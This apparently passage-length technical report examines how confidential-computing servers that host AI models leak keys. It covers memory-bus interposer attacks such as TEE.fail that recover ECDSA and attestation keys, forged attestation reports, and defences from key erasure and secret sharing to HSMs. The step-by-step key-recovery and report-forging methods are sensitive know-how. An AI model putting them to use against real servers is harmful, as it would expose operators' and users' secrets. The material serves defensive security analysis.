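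The driver's missing checks may matter more than Rowhammer itself. In a confidential server the driver runs inside the guest, and Gu and colleagues found that the host can alter some of the unencrypted fields in the queues the driver shares with the GPU. If the driver also uses those fields without checking them, a hostile host might be able to attack it without Rowhammer, though neither team tested this. NVIDIA could fix such a flaw with a driver update that checks every value, but no update can stop memory cells from disturbing their neighbours, because that is a property of the chips.

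## How a physical attacker can read a key from memory traffic

AMD could fix Fabricked with new firmware. An attacker who can open the rented server's case may be able to get its keys another way, which Intel and AMD cannot block with an update because it depends on how their current processors encrypt memory.

Memory chips keep their contents for seconds to minutes after losing power, and for hours if chilled. In a *cold-boot attack*, an attacker restarts the machine or moves the chips to another one, then searches the leftover data for keys. According to *YAVIN* (2026), which proposes a design for secure computing inside memory chips, Intel and AMD introduced memory encryption partly to stop these attacks and to stop people from tapping the wires between processor and memory.

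When memory is encrypted, an attacker who steals chilled memory chips gets only ciphertext and no key to decrypt it. Encryption gives less protection against an attacker who monitors the memory bus while the machine is running.

### Why equal ciphertexts reveal equal data

Server processors encrypt memory in small blocks, normally of 16 bytes. Let $x$ be the data in a block and $A$ the block's physical address. The memory controller computes

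$$C = E_K(x \oplus T_A) \oplus T_A$$

where $E_K$ is AES encryption with the CVM's memory key and $T_A$, the *tweak*, is a secret value that depends on the address. The tweak makes the same data look different at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Cryptographers call this *deterministic* encryption. Different data at the same address always gives different ciphertext, since otherwise the processor could not decrypt it.

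An attacker watching the memory bus can therefore tell when a value changes and when it changes back. Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at one address, and the attacker sees ciphertexts that start with 7F, then C2, then 7F again. The first and third answers must be the same. If the attacker learns that the first answer was "no", they can read every later answer at that address without breaking AES.

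A dictionary like this works only for data with few likely values. A random 256-bit key fills two blocks, and each block could hold any of $2^{128}$ values, so the watcher has nothing to compare the ciphertext with. In the attacks below, the watcher observes what a program does with the key instead of reading the stored key directly.

The encrypted link between the CVM and the GPU avoids this problem because its initialisation vector changes with every message. Intel's original SGX, for ordinary PCs, had a similar protection, using a tweak that changed on every write. This approach requires a counter for each piece of memory. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes, a terabyte of memory would need 128 gigabytes of counters, which the processor would also have to fetch and check.

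Intel gave up this protection when it moved SGX to servers. Doing so let it raise encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail*. The server version also no longer prevents an attacker from altering the ciphertext or replacing it with an old copy. Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly because of its performance, according to *TEE Anchor*.

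### How TEE.fail watches a program sign

Chuang and colleagues, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, disclosed TEE.fail in October 2025. It was the first published attack of this kind on servers with DDR5, the current generation of server memory.

Chuang and colleagues used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets other equipment read the signals. They recorded the traffic with a logic analyser, an instrument that captures digital signals. Earlier research had estimated the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

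The attacker must also control the server's operating system, for three reasons:

- The interposer sees only one of the 16 channels over which the server spreads its memory. The operating system has to place the interesting data on that channel.
- The processor's caches answer many reads without using the memory bus. The attacker has to force the data out of the caches so that it crosses the bus.
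- The recording equipment has to capture the right moment. The attacker controls when the protected program runs and synchronises it with the recording.

These requirements rule out a visitor who has a few minutes alone with the machine, but not the rented server's operator, who owns the hardware and runs the host. Because of the third requirement, shortening the time a key stays in memory gives little protection, for the same reason that it gives little protection against a host that pauses the guest.

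Chuang and colleagues watched a program multiply a known point $P$ by a secret number. In the earlier example of $13P$, the processor read the binary digits of 13, which are 1101, one at a time. Real software is often faster because it reads several digits at once and looks up the matching multiple of $P$ in a table. With two digits at a time, the calculation is:

1. Fill a table with $0$, $P$, $2P$ and $3P$.
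2. Read the first two digits, 11, which make 3. Fetch $3P$ from the table.
3. Multiply by 4 to get $12P$.
4. Read the last two digits, 01, which make 1. Fetch $P$ and add it to get $13P$.

Anyone who knows $P$ can calculate the table, but the program's choice of entries is secret. As the program fills the table, the attacker records the ciphertext of each entry in a dictionary. When the program later uses an entry, the attacker looks up its ciphertext to identify it. Entry 3 followed by entry 1 gives the bits 11 and then 01, so the secret number is 1101 in binary, or 13.

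### From one signature to the private key

The secret number in TEE.fail was the random number $k$ used to create an ECDSA signature. ECDSA, a common signature method based on elliptic curves, uses a long-lived private key $d$ and a new $k$ for each signature. Safeheron, which makes software for protecting digital assets, stresses in its account of the attack that $k$ must be unique and secret.

To sign a message with hash $h$, the program calculates $kP$ and derives a number $r$ from the result. It then calculates

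$$s = \frac{h + rd}{k} \pmod q$$

where $q$ is a large public number fixed by the choice of curve. The signature consists of $r$ and $s$. Anyone who has the message can calculate $h$, so the equation has only two unknowns, $d$ and $k$. A person who learns $k$ can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

$$d = \frac{sk - h}{r} \pmod q$$

Small numbers make this easier to follow. Let $q = 13$, $h = 4$, $r = 7$, $k = 5$ and $d = 3$. (A real program would derive $r$ from $kP$. This value just keeps the arithmetic simple.)

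The signer first computes $h + rd = 4 + 21 = 25$, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 13. Dividing by 5 modulo 13 is the same as multiplying by 8, because $5 \times 8 = 40$ leaves a remainder of 1. The signer then computes $12 \times 8 = 96$, which leaves a remainder of 5, so $s = 5$.

The attacker knows $h$, $r$ and $s$. The two-digit pieces of $k$ are 01 and 01, so the attacker sees the program use entry 1 twice and learns that $k = 5$. Then

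$$d = \frac{5 \times 5 - 4}{7} = \frac{21}{7} = 3$$

which is the private key. With numbers this small, an attacker could also try every possible $k$. Real keys have 256 bits, which gives about $10^{77}$ possibilities, so guessing is hopeless. The calculation above would still take a computer a tiny fraction of a second.

The program needs $k$ for only one signature and can erase it immediately afterwards. Erasing $k$ does not help if the attacker has already recorded the table lookups, because they can analyse the recording later.

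### Forged reports from a fully updated processor

Chuang and colleagues used this method to steal the key that Intel's attestation depends on. Each Intel server processor has a *provisioning key*, which Intel certifies. An Intel program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave holds this key and uses it to certify a second key, which signs the attestation reports. SGX and TDX both rely on this chain.

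The researchers recorded the Intel program producing a single signature and recovered the provisioning key. They could then create their own report-signing key, certify it with the stolen key and sign any report they liked. Every signature in the chain was valid. The processor had Intel's "UpToDate" status, which is meant to show that a machine has all current security updates.

A computer can produce these reports without running TDX, which is how the attacker with a laptop in the earlier example could obtain the weights key. The attacker also does not need physical access to the rented server, so guards at its data centre would not prevent the attack. The attacker can buy a different server with a genuine Intel processor, extract its provisioning key at home, and use the key to impersonate a protected server anywhere. The forged reports would all carry the identity of the purchased processor,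 so the model's owner could reject them by accepting only machines on an approved list.

### A GPU report from another machine

Chuang and colleagues also tested the attack on two AI applications that can be run with dstack, a toolkit for running applications inside TDX. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, which are interactive documents containing code, and the other is a front end for a language model. Both passed the checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing while running without any TEE protection.

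The researchers took an attestation report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, so they did not have to break a GPU. A verifier normally relies on approved guest software to reject a GPU in another machine. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can run a modified version of the software that skips this check.

The GPU's identity key was therefore still secret, and so was the attestation key it certifies. NVIDIA's signature was valid for a real GPU somewhere else, but users of the language model could not have told from the reports that the operator could read their prompts. If the same attacker got a broker to release a weights key, the operator would have the model too.

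The demonstration covered a front end and did not include stealing a company's model from a commercial key-release service. A broker that accepted any genuine Intel processor would be open to the same forgery, but one that limited which machines could receive a key might not be.

### AMD processors with ciphertext hiding

AMD's processors also use deterministic memory encryption, and until recently an attacker could exploit it without an interposer. SEV-SNP stopped the host from changing a guest's encrypted memory but let it read the ciphertext. In a thesis on current TEEs, Wilke showed that an attacker could learn the guest's data by watching this ciphertext change. SGX and TDX prevent the simple form of this attack because they also stop host software from reading the ciphertext.

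Constant-time code can still leak a key through memory traffic. Such code might read every entry in a table and keep only the one it needs, so that a host watching the addresses can't tell which entry it kept. But the program has to store that entry somewhere, and the ciphertext at that address depends on which entry it chose.

The Ciphertext Hiding feature in AMD's Zen 5 server processors stops the host from reading a guest's ciphertext. The ciphertext still travels over the memory bus, where an interposer can record it. Chuang and colleagues recorded it on a Zen 5 system and extracted ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine, even though OpenSSL was using its constant-time code.

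The attack on the memory bus exposed keys that belonged to software in the guest, but not AMD's attestation key, because AMD and Intel keep their attestation keys in different places. *TEE Anchor* lists only Intel's SGX and TDX as holding the attestation key in main memory. On AMD's chips, the security processor signs the reports, and the attack did not reach its secrets.

Some attacks can still reach those secrets. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation key from AMD's older "Milan" processors. They first ran their own code on the security processor, then used weak access controls to read the secret from the chip's fuses. The attack exploits faults in that generation of chips and does not depend on deterministic encryption.

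### Which of the server's keys are at risk

An attacker watching the memory bus could steal some of the rented server's keys much more easily than others. For comparison, Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its data private. All its validators, the computers that run the network, share one master key, and each also has its own elliptic-curve private key. The researchers extracted one validator's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking Intel's provisioning key.

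An attacker could steal the weights key in the same way. If the key-release exchange uses elliptic curves, the server multiplies a point by its temporary private key, $sk$, when the weights key arrives. An attacker who records the memory traffic during that multiplication might recover $sk$ and use it to decrypt the weights key from recorded network traffic. Erasing both keys seconds later would not prevent this. Chuang and colleagues did not test this attack on an AI server, but they stole Secret's master key without reading a symmetric key from the bus.

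| Key | What somebody watching the bus could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights key | Probably not read it directly, because it is random and symmetric. Might obtain it through the temporary private key or a forged report | A similar theft on Secret |
| Request key | Might recover it during an elliptic-curve operation | Extraction of a validator's private key from SGX |
| Response-signing key | Might recover it from the per-signature secret, if the server uses ECDSA | Extraction of OpenSSL signing keys on AMD Zen 5 |
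| Intel attestation key | Recover it and forge reports | Extraction from a fully updated machine |
| AMD attestation key | No known method | Theft of the root secret on older chips, by software |
| GPU attestation key | No known method, because it never leaves the GPU | Use of another machine's report, with no theft of the key |

Another reason the request key and response-signing key are at greater risk is that the server uses them throughout the thirty days, so an attacker who misses one operation can record the next. The attacker can also make the server sign an answer by sending it a prompt. The attacker can record the arrival of the weights key only when the server starts, although a hostile operator can trigger this by restarting it.

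### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two other attacks from 2025 work on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap, by many of the same researchers as TEE.fail, also records ciphertext without changing the memory traffic. SC Media reports that WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes.

Battering RAM is an active attack. Its interposer changes the address signals on their way to the memory module so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. When the processor reads an address that the attacker is allowed to use, the module returns the victim's data. Intel states that the method gives arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX. An attacker with that access does not need a dictionary or a table lookup, and could copy a random symmetric key as easily as any other data.

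| | Memory | Method | Equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Passive: records ciphertext | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Active: redirects addresses | About $50 | Plaintext access to SGX memory, and a way around attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Passive: records ciphertext | Under $1,000 | Provisioning key for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from a guest on AMD Zen 5 |

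The SEV-SNP result comes from the Battering RAM team's conference abstract, as reproduced by cysecstream (2026). In 2024, the same team created overlapping addresses with an attack called BadRAM. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for such overlaps at startup. Battering RAM's interposer creates the overlap only after that check. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the attack needs only limited physical access to a server's motherboard.

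Intel says that an optional setting on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives extra protection against this sort of attack. The setting makes the processor check cryptographically whether anyone has altered the contents of memory. It is unlikely to stop TEE.fail, because a passive attacker does not alter memory. Chuang and colleagues attacked a fifth-generation Xeon but do not state whether the setting was on.

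### Should confidential computing withstand physical attacks?

Intel and AMD both say their products are not meant to stop these attacks. Intel points to a paper it published in 2021, which said that server SGX offers only limited confidentiality, and no protection against altered or replayed data, if the attacker has physical access. Intel does not plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

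The companies made this exclusion before the attacks. They gave up stronger encryption so that they could protect a terabyte of memory, and they told technical readers about the limit years earlier. To use an interposer at a large cloud provider, an attacker would have to get past strong building security, open a server and take over its operating system. The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud provider but worries about bugs in its software or a dishonest administrator working remotely.

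Chuang and colleagues argue that many people use TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine in any location if it passes attestation. BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, handles millions of dollars each month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review, describes how the WireTap researchers joined Secret's test network with a forged report and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. They recommended that such networks stop accepting arbitrary machines.

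Descriptions of the technology may also have given customers a different impression. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEEs as a way to separate who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Whoever runs the chip usually has physical access to it. An Ars Technica article, republished by wombatech (2025), found more than a dozen organisations whose assurances about TEEs were confusing, misleading or false. In the article, security researcher HD Moore said he was surprised that Intel and AMD would say that "physical access is somehow out of scope when it's the entire point".

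In the same article, Meta said that WhatsApp's use of SEV-SNP has additional protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers. It did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from an AMD TEE. A service can therefore limit what an attacker does with a forged identity and still be vulnerable to key theft from its own machines.

The case of a rented server supports the researchers' argument, because the customer wants protection from the operator, who can install an interposer. If the operator is a large cloud provider with strict controls on its staff, the customer may decide that the risk is small, but the attestation report does not help the customer judge the provider. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, also objected in the Ars Technica article that users cannot tell where the hardware is. Intel now advises customers to understand the physical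 protection of the machines they rely on, and says that machine owners can show which machines they control.

The decision not to issue a CVE for TEE.fail leaves key brokers with no fixed version to require, so a vulnerable machine still passes as fully updated. By contrast, a broker can require the firmware that fixes Fabricked.

### Changes in newer processors

Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption in its current processors with a microcode update. Chuang's team expects attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers also ruled out a software or firmware fix. A lasting fix would require new chips, and *TEE Anchor* concluded in September 2026 that waiting for such a fix was not realistic.

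It is unclear whether AMD's latest server processors, the Zen 6 chips codenamed Venice, provide a new form of memory encryption. AMD is already shipping the chips, and manufacturers plan to sell servers with them in the last quarter of 2026. ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* lists the main security improvements as new cryptography in the root of trust, a government certification and protected connections to devices. It does not mention a new form of memory encryption, but a short news report could easily have left that out, so a buyer would need to ask AMD. Intel's next high-end Xeon, codenamed Diamond Rapids, is due in 2027.

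Even if new processors had better encryption, an attacker could still take the provisioning key from an older Intel machine and use it to forge reports. The model's owner would not get the full benefit of the new encryption until the key broker stopped accepting the older processors.

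## Erasing keys, splitting them and keeping them out of server memory

An owner limited to today's processors can still change what an attacker would find on the rented server. The server can erase a key immediately after using it. Several machines can each hold a share of the key, so that none stores all of it. Software can keep the key in processor registers instead of memory, or a separate device can hold it and do the server's calculations with it.

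### Why overwriting a key can fail

If the rented server actually erases its weights key at 09:10, a bug that exposes the server's memory on day 12 cannot reveal the key. Erasure takes almost no work, since an AES key is at most 32 bytes long. But a program that appears to erase a key may leave it in memory or erase only one of several copies.

If the program that loads the model ends by overwriting the key with zeroes, the compiler may delete that step and leave the key in memory, even though a reviewer will still see the erasure in the source code. Compilers remove work that cannot affect a program's results, and this program never reads the key's memory again.

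Programmers can avoid this with functions that the compiler has to leave in place, such as `explicit_bzero` on Linux, `SecureZeroMemory` on Windows and `memset_explicit` in the 2023 version of the C language. These functions erase only the memory that the programmer points them at, and there may be other copies:

- A cipher library expands an AES key into a set of *round keys*, one for each stage of the calculation, and keeps them in its own memory. Anyone who finds the round keys can work out the original key.
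- Much AI software uses Python, in which a program cannot overwrite an ordinary string of bytes. It can only stop using the string and wait for Python to reuse the memory. In Java, the garbage collector may also move a key to a new place and leave the old copy behind.
- When the operating system switches from one program to another, it saves the first program's registers in memory, including any that contain part of a key.

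Saved registers can leak even inside a TEE. When an interrupt stops a program in Intel's SGX, the processor saves the program's registers in protected memory. *TALUS* (Chakraborty, Schwarz and Bugiel, 2023) cites three attacks showing that this leaves copies in the processor's internal buffers, where an attacker can read them. A hostile operating system can cause an interrupt at any time.

A good precaution is to give the weights key to a small program that decrypts the model and then exits. Linux normally wipes a program's old memory only when it gives that memory to another program, but the optional `init_on_free` setting makes Linux wipe the memory as soon as it is freed. The key is still readable while the program runs, and a host that can pause the guest can extend that time indefinitely.

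### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the units of hardware or software that hold keys and calculate with them. It takes its technical requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which calls erasure *zeroisation* and has four security levels:

| Level | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The module must provide a way to erase every unprotected secret key. The operator may do this by hand, for example by reformatting a disk. |
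| 2 and 3 | The module must overwrite the keys itself, erase temporary secrets when it no longer needs them, and indicate when it has finished. |
| 4 | Erasure must be immediate and impossible to interrupt, and must include keys that the module stores in encrypted form. |

A library running on an ordinary operating system can reach level 2 at most. The requirements also apply only within the module, so if the inference program copies the weights key from a certified library into its own variable, the certificate does not cover that copy.

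### Wiping a GPU

The GPU needs its own way of erasing data, because it holds the decrypted weights and one copy of every session key. According to Gu and colleagues, whose account draws largely on NVIDIA's patents, the SEC2 security processor does this. When the driver frees memory that held sensitive data, it can send SEC2 a signed command to wipe that memory. SEC2 can also reset the whole GPU, deleting the session keys and wiping the memory before anything else in the machine can access it.

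This order protects the weights from a host that tries to turn off confidential mode. The mode changes only after a reset, so there should be nothing left to read by the time the barrier is down.

However, the reset deletes only the GPU's copies of the session keys. The copies in the CVM's memory last until the software overwrites them or the CVM shuts down, and a thief could use one to decrypt an old recording of the encrypted weights. A server that keeps running after it resets its GPU should therefore erase the CVM's copies too.

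### Splitting a key into shares

Erasure does not help with a key that must stay available for months. *Secret sharing* divides such a key among $n$ holders so that any $t$ of them can rebuild it, while fewer than $t$ learn nothing about it. The best-known method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line.

Take $t = 2$, $n = 3$ and a secret $d = 9$, with all arithmetic modulo 13. The person splitting the secret picks a random slope, say 5, and uses the line

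$$f(x) = 9 + 5x \pmod{13}$$

The three shares are $f(1) = 1$, $f(2) = 6$ and $f(3) = 11$. The secret is $f(0)$, the value where the line crosses the vertical axis.

The first and third holders can find the secret together. Their values differ by 10 over a distance of 2, so the slope is 5. Going back one step from $f(1)$ gives $1 - 5 = -4$, which is 9 modulo 13. The second holder alone knows only that the line passes through 6 at $x = 2$. Exactly one such line exists for each possible secret from 0 to 12, so the share doesn't make any of them more likely. For a larger $t$, the line becomes a curve that takes $t$ points to determine.

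Once the key is split, a thief must break into $t$ machines instead of one. The owner has to run those machines, and a server that needs the key must wait for $t$ of them to reply. The machine that combines the shares also has the whole key in its memory.

### EigenAI's temporary reconstruction

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) use secret sharing in *EigenAI*, a system for checking whether an AI operator ran the model it claims to have used. The operator encrypts each request and answer with a public key and publishes the ciphertext. Anyone can dispute the answer for a limited time afterwards. If someone does, a committee of verifiers reruns the request and votes on whether the output is identical, byte for byte.

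The verifiers need the matching private key to read the request. A network of key servers holds it in $t$-of-$n$ shares, and each verifier obtains it as follows:

1. The verifier starts an enclave with the approved software and sends its attestation report to each key server.
2. Each key server checks the report and sends its share over an encrypted connection.
3. The enclave rebuilds the private key in volatile memory, decrypts the request and answer, and runs the model.
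4. When it has finished, the enclave erases the key and its other secrets.

Between disputes, no machine holds the whole key, which is an improvement on a server that keeps its request key in memory for thirty days. During a dispute, every committee member rebuilds the key, which creates a separate exposure window on each verifier. If each of 20 enclaves independently had a 1% chance of leaking the key (both numbers are illustrative), the chance that at least one leaked it would be $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. A leaked key would decrypt everything that operators had encrypted to it, not just the disputed answer.

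An attacker can also choose when the windows occur, because any party may file a dispute. The enclave doesn't need the key after decrypting the request, so it could shorten each window by erasing the key before running the model rather than afterwards.

Splitting the key doesn't protect it from forged attestation. An attacker who has extracted an Intel provisioning key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could send a false report to each key server. If the servers all apply the same check, they will all release their shares, however large $t$ is. Alves and colleagues assume that the TEEs are sound, and a forged report would defeat all three defences they list against a compromised TEE, which are attestation, checks on the measured code and encrypted connections to the key servers. Their scheme does protect against a dishonest or compromised key server.

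The published design also lists the operator among the parties who never see plaintext. But the operator runs the model on the request and encrypts the result, so this can be true only if the operator's machine is also protected.

### Using a shared key without rebuilding it

In *threshold decryption* and *threshold signing*, the holders use their shares separately and combine only the results. The secret in the example above can be written as a weighted sum of the first and third shares:

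$$d = 8 \times 1 + 6 \times 11 = 74 = 9 \pmod{13}$$

The weights 8 and 6 depend only on which holders take part, and are not secret. Now suppose $d$ is a request key, and a user sets up an encrypted connection by sending a point $C$ on an elliptic curve. The server needs $dC$. The first holder calculates $1C$, the third calculates $11C$, and the server adds them up with the same weights:

$$8(1C) + 6(11C) = 74C = 9C$$

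The curve in this small example has 13 points, so $13C$ is zero and $74C$ equals $9C$. The server has its result, but no machine has had 9 in its memory. With a curve of realistic size, the server could not work out a holder's share from that holder's result. The holders can also create their shares jointly, so the complete key never exists.

This removes the reconstruction window that EigenAI leaves open. In return, every use of the key requires messages to and from $t$ machines. It suits some of the rented server's keys better than others:

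- A request key works as in the example. An intruder in the server can read $dC$ and use it to decrypt that user's connection, but cannot use it for any other.
- A response-signing key works just as easily with Schnorr signatures, whose formula uses only addition and multiplication by public numbers. ECDSA divides by the per-signature secret $k$, so threshold versions of it need more elaborate protocols.
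- A weights key gains little. Holders could jointly decrypt a message containing it, but the result would be the weights key itself, in the server's memory.

### Keys that stay in registers

*TRESOR Runs Encryption Securely Outside RAM* (Müller, Freiling and Dewald, 2011) describes TRESOR, a Linux kernel modification that does AES encryption entirely inside the processor. Its purpose is to keep a disk-encryption key away from anyone who can read memory chips.

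TRESOR stores the key in four *debug registers*, which programmers normally use to pause a program when it reaches a chosen address. On a 64-bit processor, these registers together hold 256 bits, the length of the longest AES key. Few programs need them, and ordinary programs must ask the kernel to read them. TRESOR changes the kernel to refuse such requests.

To encrypt a block of data, TRESOR does the following:

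1. It stops the kernel from switching to another program, since a switch would save the registers to memory.
2. It copies the key into working registers and calculates the round keys there. Most software stores the round keys in memory and reuses them, but TRESOR recalculates them for every block.
3. It encrypts the block, using the processor's built-in AES instructions.
4. It clears the working registers and lets the kernel switch programs again.

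The key enters memory briefly when the computer starts, because TRESOR derives it from a password. TRESOR then overwrites the traces before any other program runs. The user has to type the password again when the computer wakes from sleep.

Despite the extra work, Müller and colleagues found TRESOR as fast as standard AES software. On processors without AES instructions, it is about six times slower, according to the project's page at FAU, a university in Erlangen. The newest version listed there is for Linux 3.18.5, a kernel from early 2015, so the owner of the rented server could not simply install it.

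TRESOR protects a key from leaked memory, but not from an intruder who controls the kernel and can read the debug registers directly. In 2012 other researchers did this by inserting their own code into the kernel through a port with direct access to memory. TRESOR also has room for just one key and handles only AES, whereas the rented server has 44 session keys and needs elliptic-curve keys too. Müller and colleagues mention a similar system, Loop-Amnesia, that supports many keys by keeping them encrypted in memory and only the master key in registers.

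In a CVM, TRESOR can stop the guest kernel from saving registers, but it cannot stop the host from interrupting the guest. When the host does so on SEV-SNP or TDX, the processor saves the guest's registers in encrypted memory. This creates the copy that TRESOR was meant to avoid, although the host should be unable to read it.

### Intel's withdrawal of Key Locker

Intel built a similar idea, called Key Locker, into some of its processors. The processor holds an internal *wrapping key* that no instruction lets software read. A program gives the processor an AES key and gets back a *handle*, which is the same key encrypted with the wrapping key. From then on, the program encrypts and decrypts by passing the handle to special instructions. In *Support AES algorithm using Key Locker instructions*, Lutomirski (2021) quotes Chang Bae, who submitted the code to Linux, describing how this reduces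 the exposure of keys in memory.

The original key is readable until the program exchanges it for a handle and erases it. After that, a thief who copies the program's memory gets only the handle, which is useless on a machine with a different wrapping key. An intruder who stays on the server can still use the handle there. Unlike TRESOR, Key Locker can protect any number of AES keys, because the handles are stored in ordinary memory.

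Intel is dropping Key Locker, which it introduced with its Tiger Lake processors. Phoronix's *Intel Back To Working On Key Locker For Linux* reports that Intel's engineers worked on Linux support from 2020 and were held up by a significant performance problem. In July 2025 Intel announced in its processor manual that products from 2025 onwards would not have Key Locker. That month Wang (2025), in *Remove WIDEKL feature from Pantherlake and Clearwaterforest*, changed the LLVM compiler to match. The change covers Clearwater Forest, a server processor, but LLVM still lists Key Locker for some older chips, including the Sierra Forest server processor. GCC, the other main open-source compiler, made the same change in its *i386* update. An owner who designed a new service around Key Locker would be tying the service to hardware that Intel has stopped developing.

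### Keys in a separate device

A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a dedicated device that, like a TPM, uses its keys without exporting them, so the server cannot leak them through a bug, a crash dump or a forgotten copy. The device also generates the per-signature secret $k$ internally, so an interposer on the server's memory bus can record neither the key nor $k$.

The device cannot check whether a request is legitimate. On the rented server, it would receive the hash of an answer and sign it, whether or not the approved model produced that answer. An intruder who controls the server can therefore get signatures on false answers for as long as they stay there. If the device holds the request key, the intruder can also send it data from old connections recorded on the network and have it recover their secrets, unless the protocol used temporary keys that the server has since erased. The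 holders of a threshold key have the same problem because they also act on the server's requests.

The intruder still has no copy of the key to use elsewhere, and the device can log requests and limit their rate. If it allows eight signatures a second, an intruder who controls the server for an hour can get at most 28,800. The owner can also compare the log with the answers the server sent.

TPMs can also *seal* a secret, which means encrypting it so that the TPM will decrypt it only if the computer has started with particular software. Sealing the weights key lets the server restart without contacting the key broker, but unsealing puts the key back in the server's memory, where it is exposed again. Sealing therefore protects the key only while the server is off or running the wrong software. To protect the key during use, the TPM itself has to do the calculations that use it.

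### TALUS: joining an enclave to a TPM

A TPM in the rented server creates a further problem, since the host controls the connection to it. An enclave that used the TPM would normally have to send its requests through the operating system it doesn't trust. TALUS is a design by Chakraborty and colleagues that connects Intel's SGX directly to a TPM. It has three main protections:

- The processor and the TPM encrypt their messages, so that neither the operating system nor somebody tapping the wires between them can read or change them.
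- The TPM distinguishes requests that come from the processor's own protected layer from those that come from the operating system or an ordinary program.
- The TPM also checks which enclave is asking, using the enclave's measurement, so that one enclave cannot use another's keys.

Some secrets must still move from the TPM to the processor. TALUS loads them directly into registers built for MPX, an abandoned Intel feature, so they do not pass through the shared buffers that earlier attacks exploited. If an interrupt arrives, the processor encrypts the contents of those registers before saving them.

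TALUS also gives the enclave a counter that an attacker cannot reset. Many attacks on TEEs require the attacker to run the same program repeatedly, and the enclave can use the counter to refuse to run it after a fixed number of times. On the rented server, a counter like this could stop a hostile operator from restarting the machine over and over to get new chances at the weights key.

TALUS is not yet commercially available. It requires changes to the processor's microcode, which only Intel can make, so Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrated the complete design in an emulator. They measured an average overhead of 21.6% on a real SGX processor with a real TPM, but that test did not protect the connection from the operating system. The design assumes that the enclave's code has no ordinary software bugs, and an intruder who took over the enclave could use the TPM just as the enclave does.

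### Are these devices fast enough?

In the earlier signing example, the rented server sent two answers a second. In Duddu and He's system, one answer can need four signed statements, so the server might need eight signatures a second, or one every 125 milliseconds.

Signing speeds vary widely between hardware models. A TPM chip takes roughly tens of milliseconds to a few tenths of a second to make a signature, so it might barely keep up with signing every answer, or fall behind. Manufacturers of network HSMs advertise from about a thousand to more than ten thousand signatures a second, which would be enough for a large group of servers. Reaching an HSM in the same data centre adds about a millisecond, which a user waiting seconds for an answer would not notice. TALUS adds several milliseconds to some operations, but Chakraborty and colleagues describe these as rarely used, so their average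 is a poor guide to the delay from signing every answer.

Batching makes even a slow TPM practical. If the server combines a second's worth of answers in a Merkle tree, the TPM has to sign only one hash a second, however many answers there are.

To keep the session keys between the CVM and the GPU out of server memory, a separate device would have to process all of the data encrypted with them. Asad and Grunseid's figures work out at about half a megabyte of data for each call to the decryption function, so at 10 gigabytes a second the device would have to handle about 20,000 calls a second.

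| Key | Could a separate device hold it? |
|---|---|
| Weights key | Only if the device decrypted the whole model. Otherwise it has to hand over the key. |
| Request key | Yes. The server needs it mainly when a user connects. |
| Session keys | No. They encrypt too much data. |
| Response-signing key | Yes, with an HSM, or with a TPM if the server signs answers in batches. |
| GPU attestation key | The GPU already keeps it inside. |

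### Hiding the model from an unprotected GPU

No separate device can hold the weights, because a GPU has to compute with them. Some researchers have tried to avoid needing a protected GPU by disguising the weights and keeping only a small secret inside a TEE. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed how such a design can fail even if the TEE leaks nothing.

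One of the designs they studied, TransLinkGuard, shuffles the rows of the model's weight matrices before sending the model to the customer. The GPU gets the shuffled weights, and the TEE keeps the *permutation*, the record of how they were shuffled. Let $x$ be the numbers going into one step of the model and $V$ the real weights for that step. The TEE and the GPU calculate $xV$ together:

1. The TEE adds random noise $r$ to $x$, shuffles the result to match the shuffled weights, and sends it to the GPU.
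2. The GPU multiplies by the shuffled weights and gets $(x + r)V$, which equals $xV + rV$.
3. The TEE subtracts $rV$ to get $xV$.

The noise hides the permutation from the GPU's owner. But the TEE needs $rV$, and calculating it takes as much work as the multiplication the GPU was meant to take over. For an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model, Saini and colleagues found that this made the system 37 to 55 times slower than a version with a shortcut. With a 128-token prompt, users would wait 187 seconds for the first word instead of 3.6.

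The shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors at the start, ten in the main experiments, and compute $rV$ for each. The TEE then makes new noise by adding these vectors in random proportions. Each combination looks different, but all of them are built from the same few vectors.

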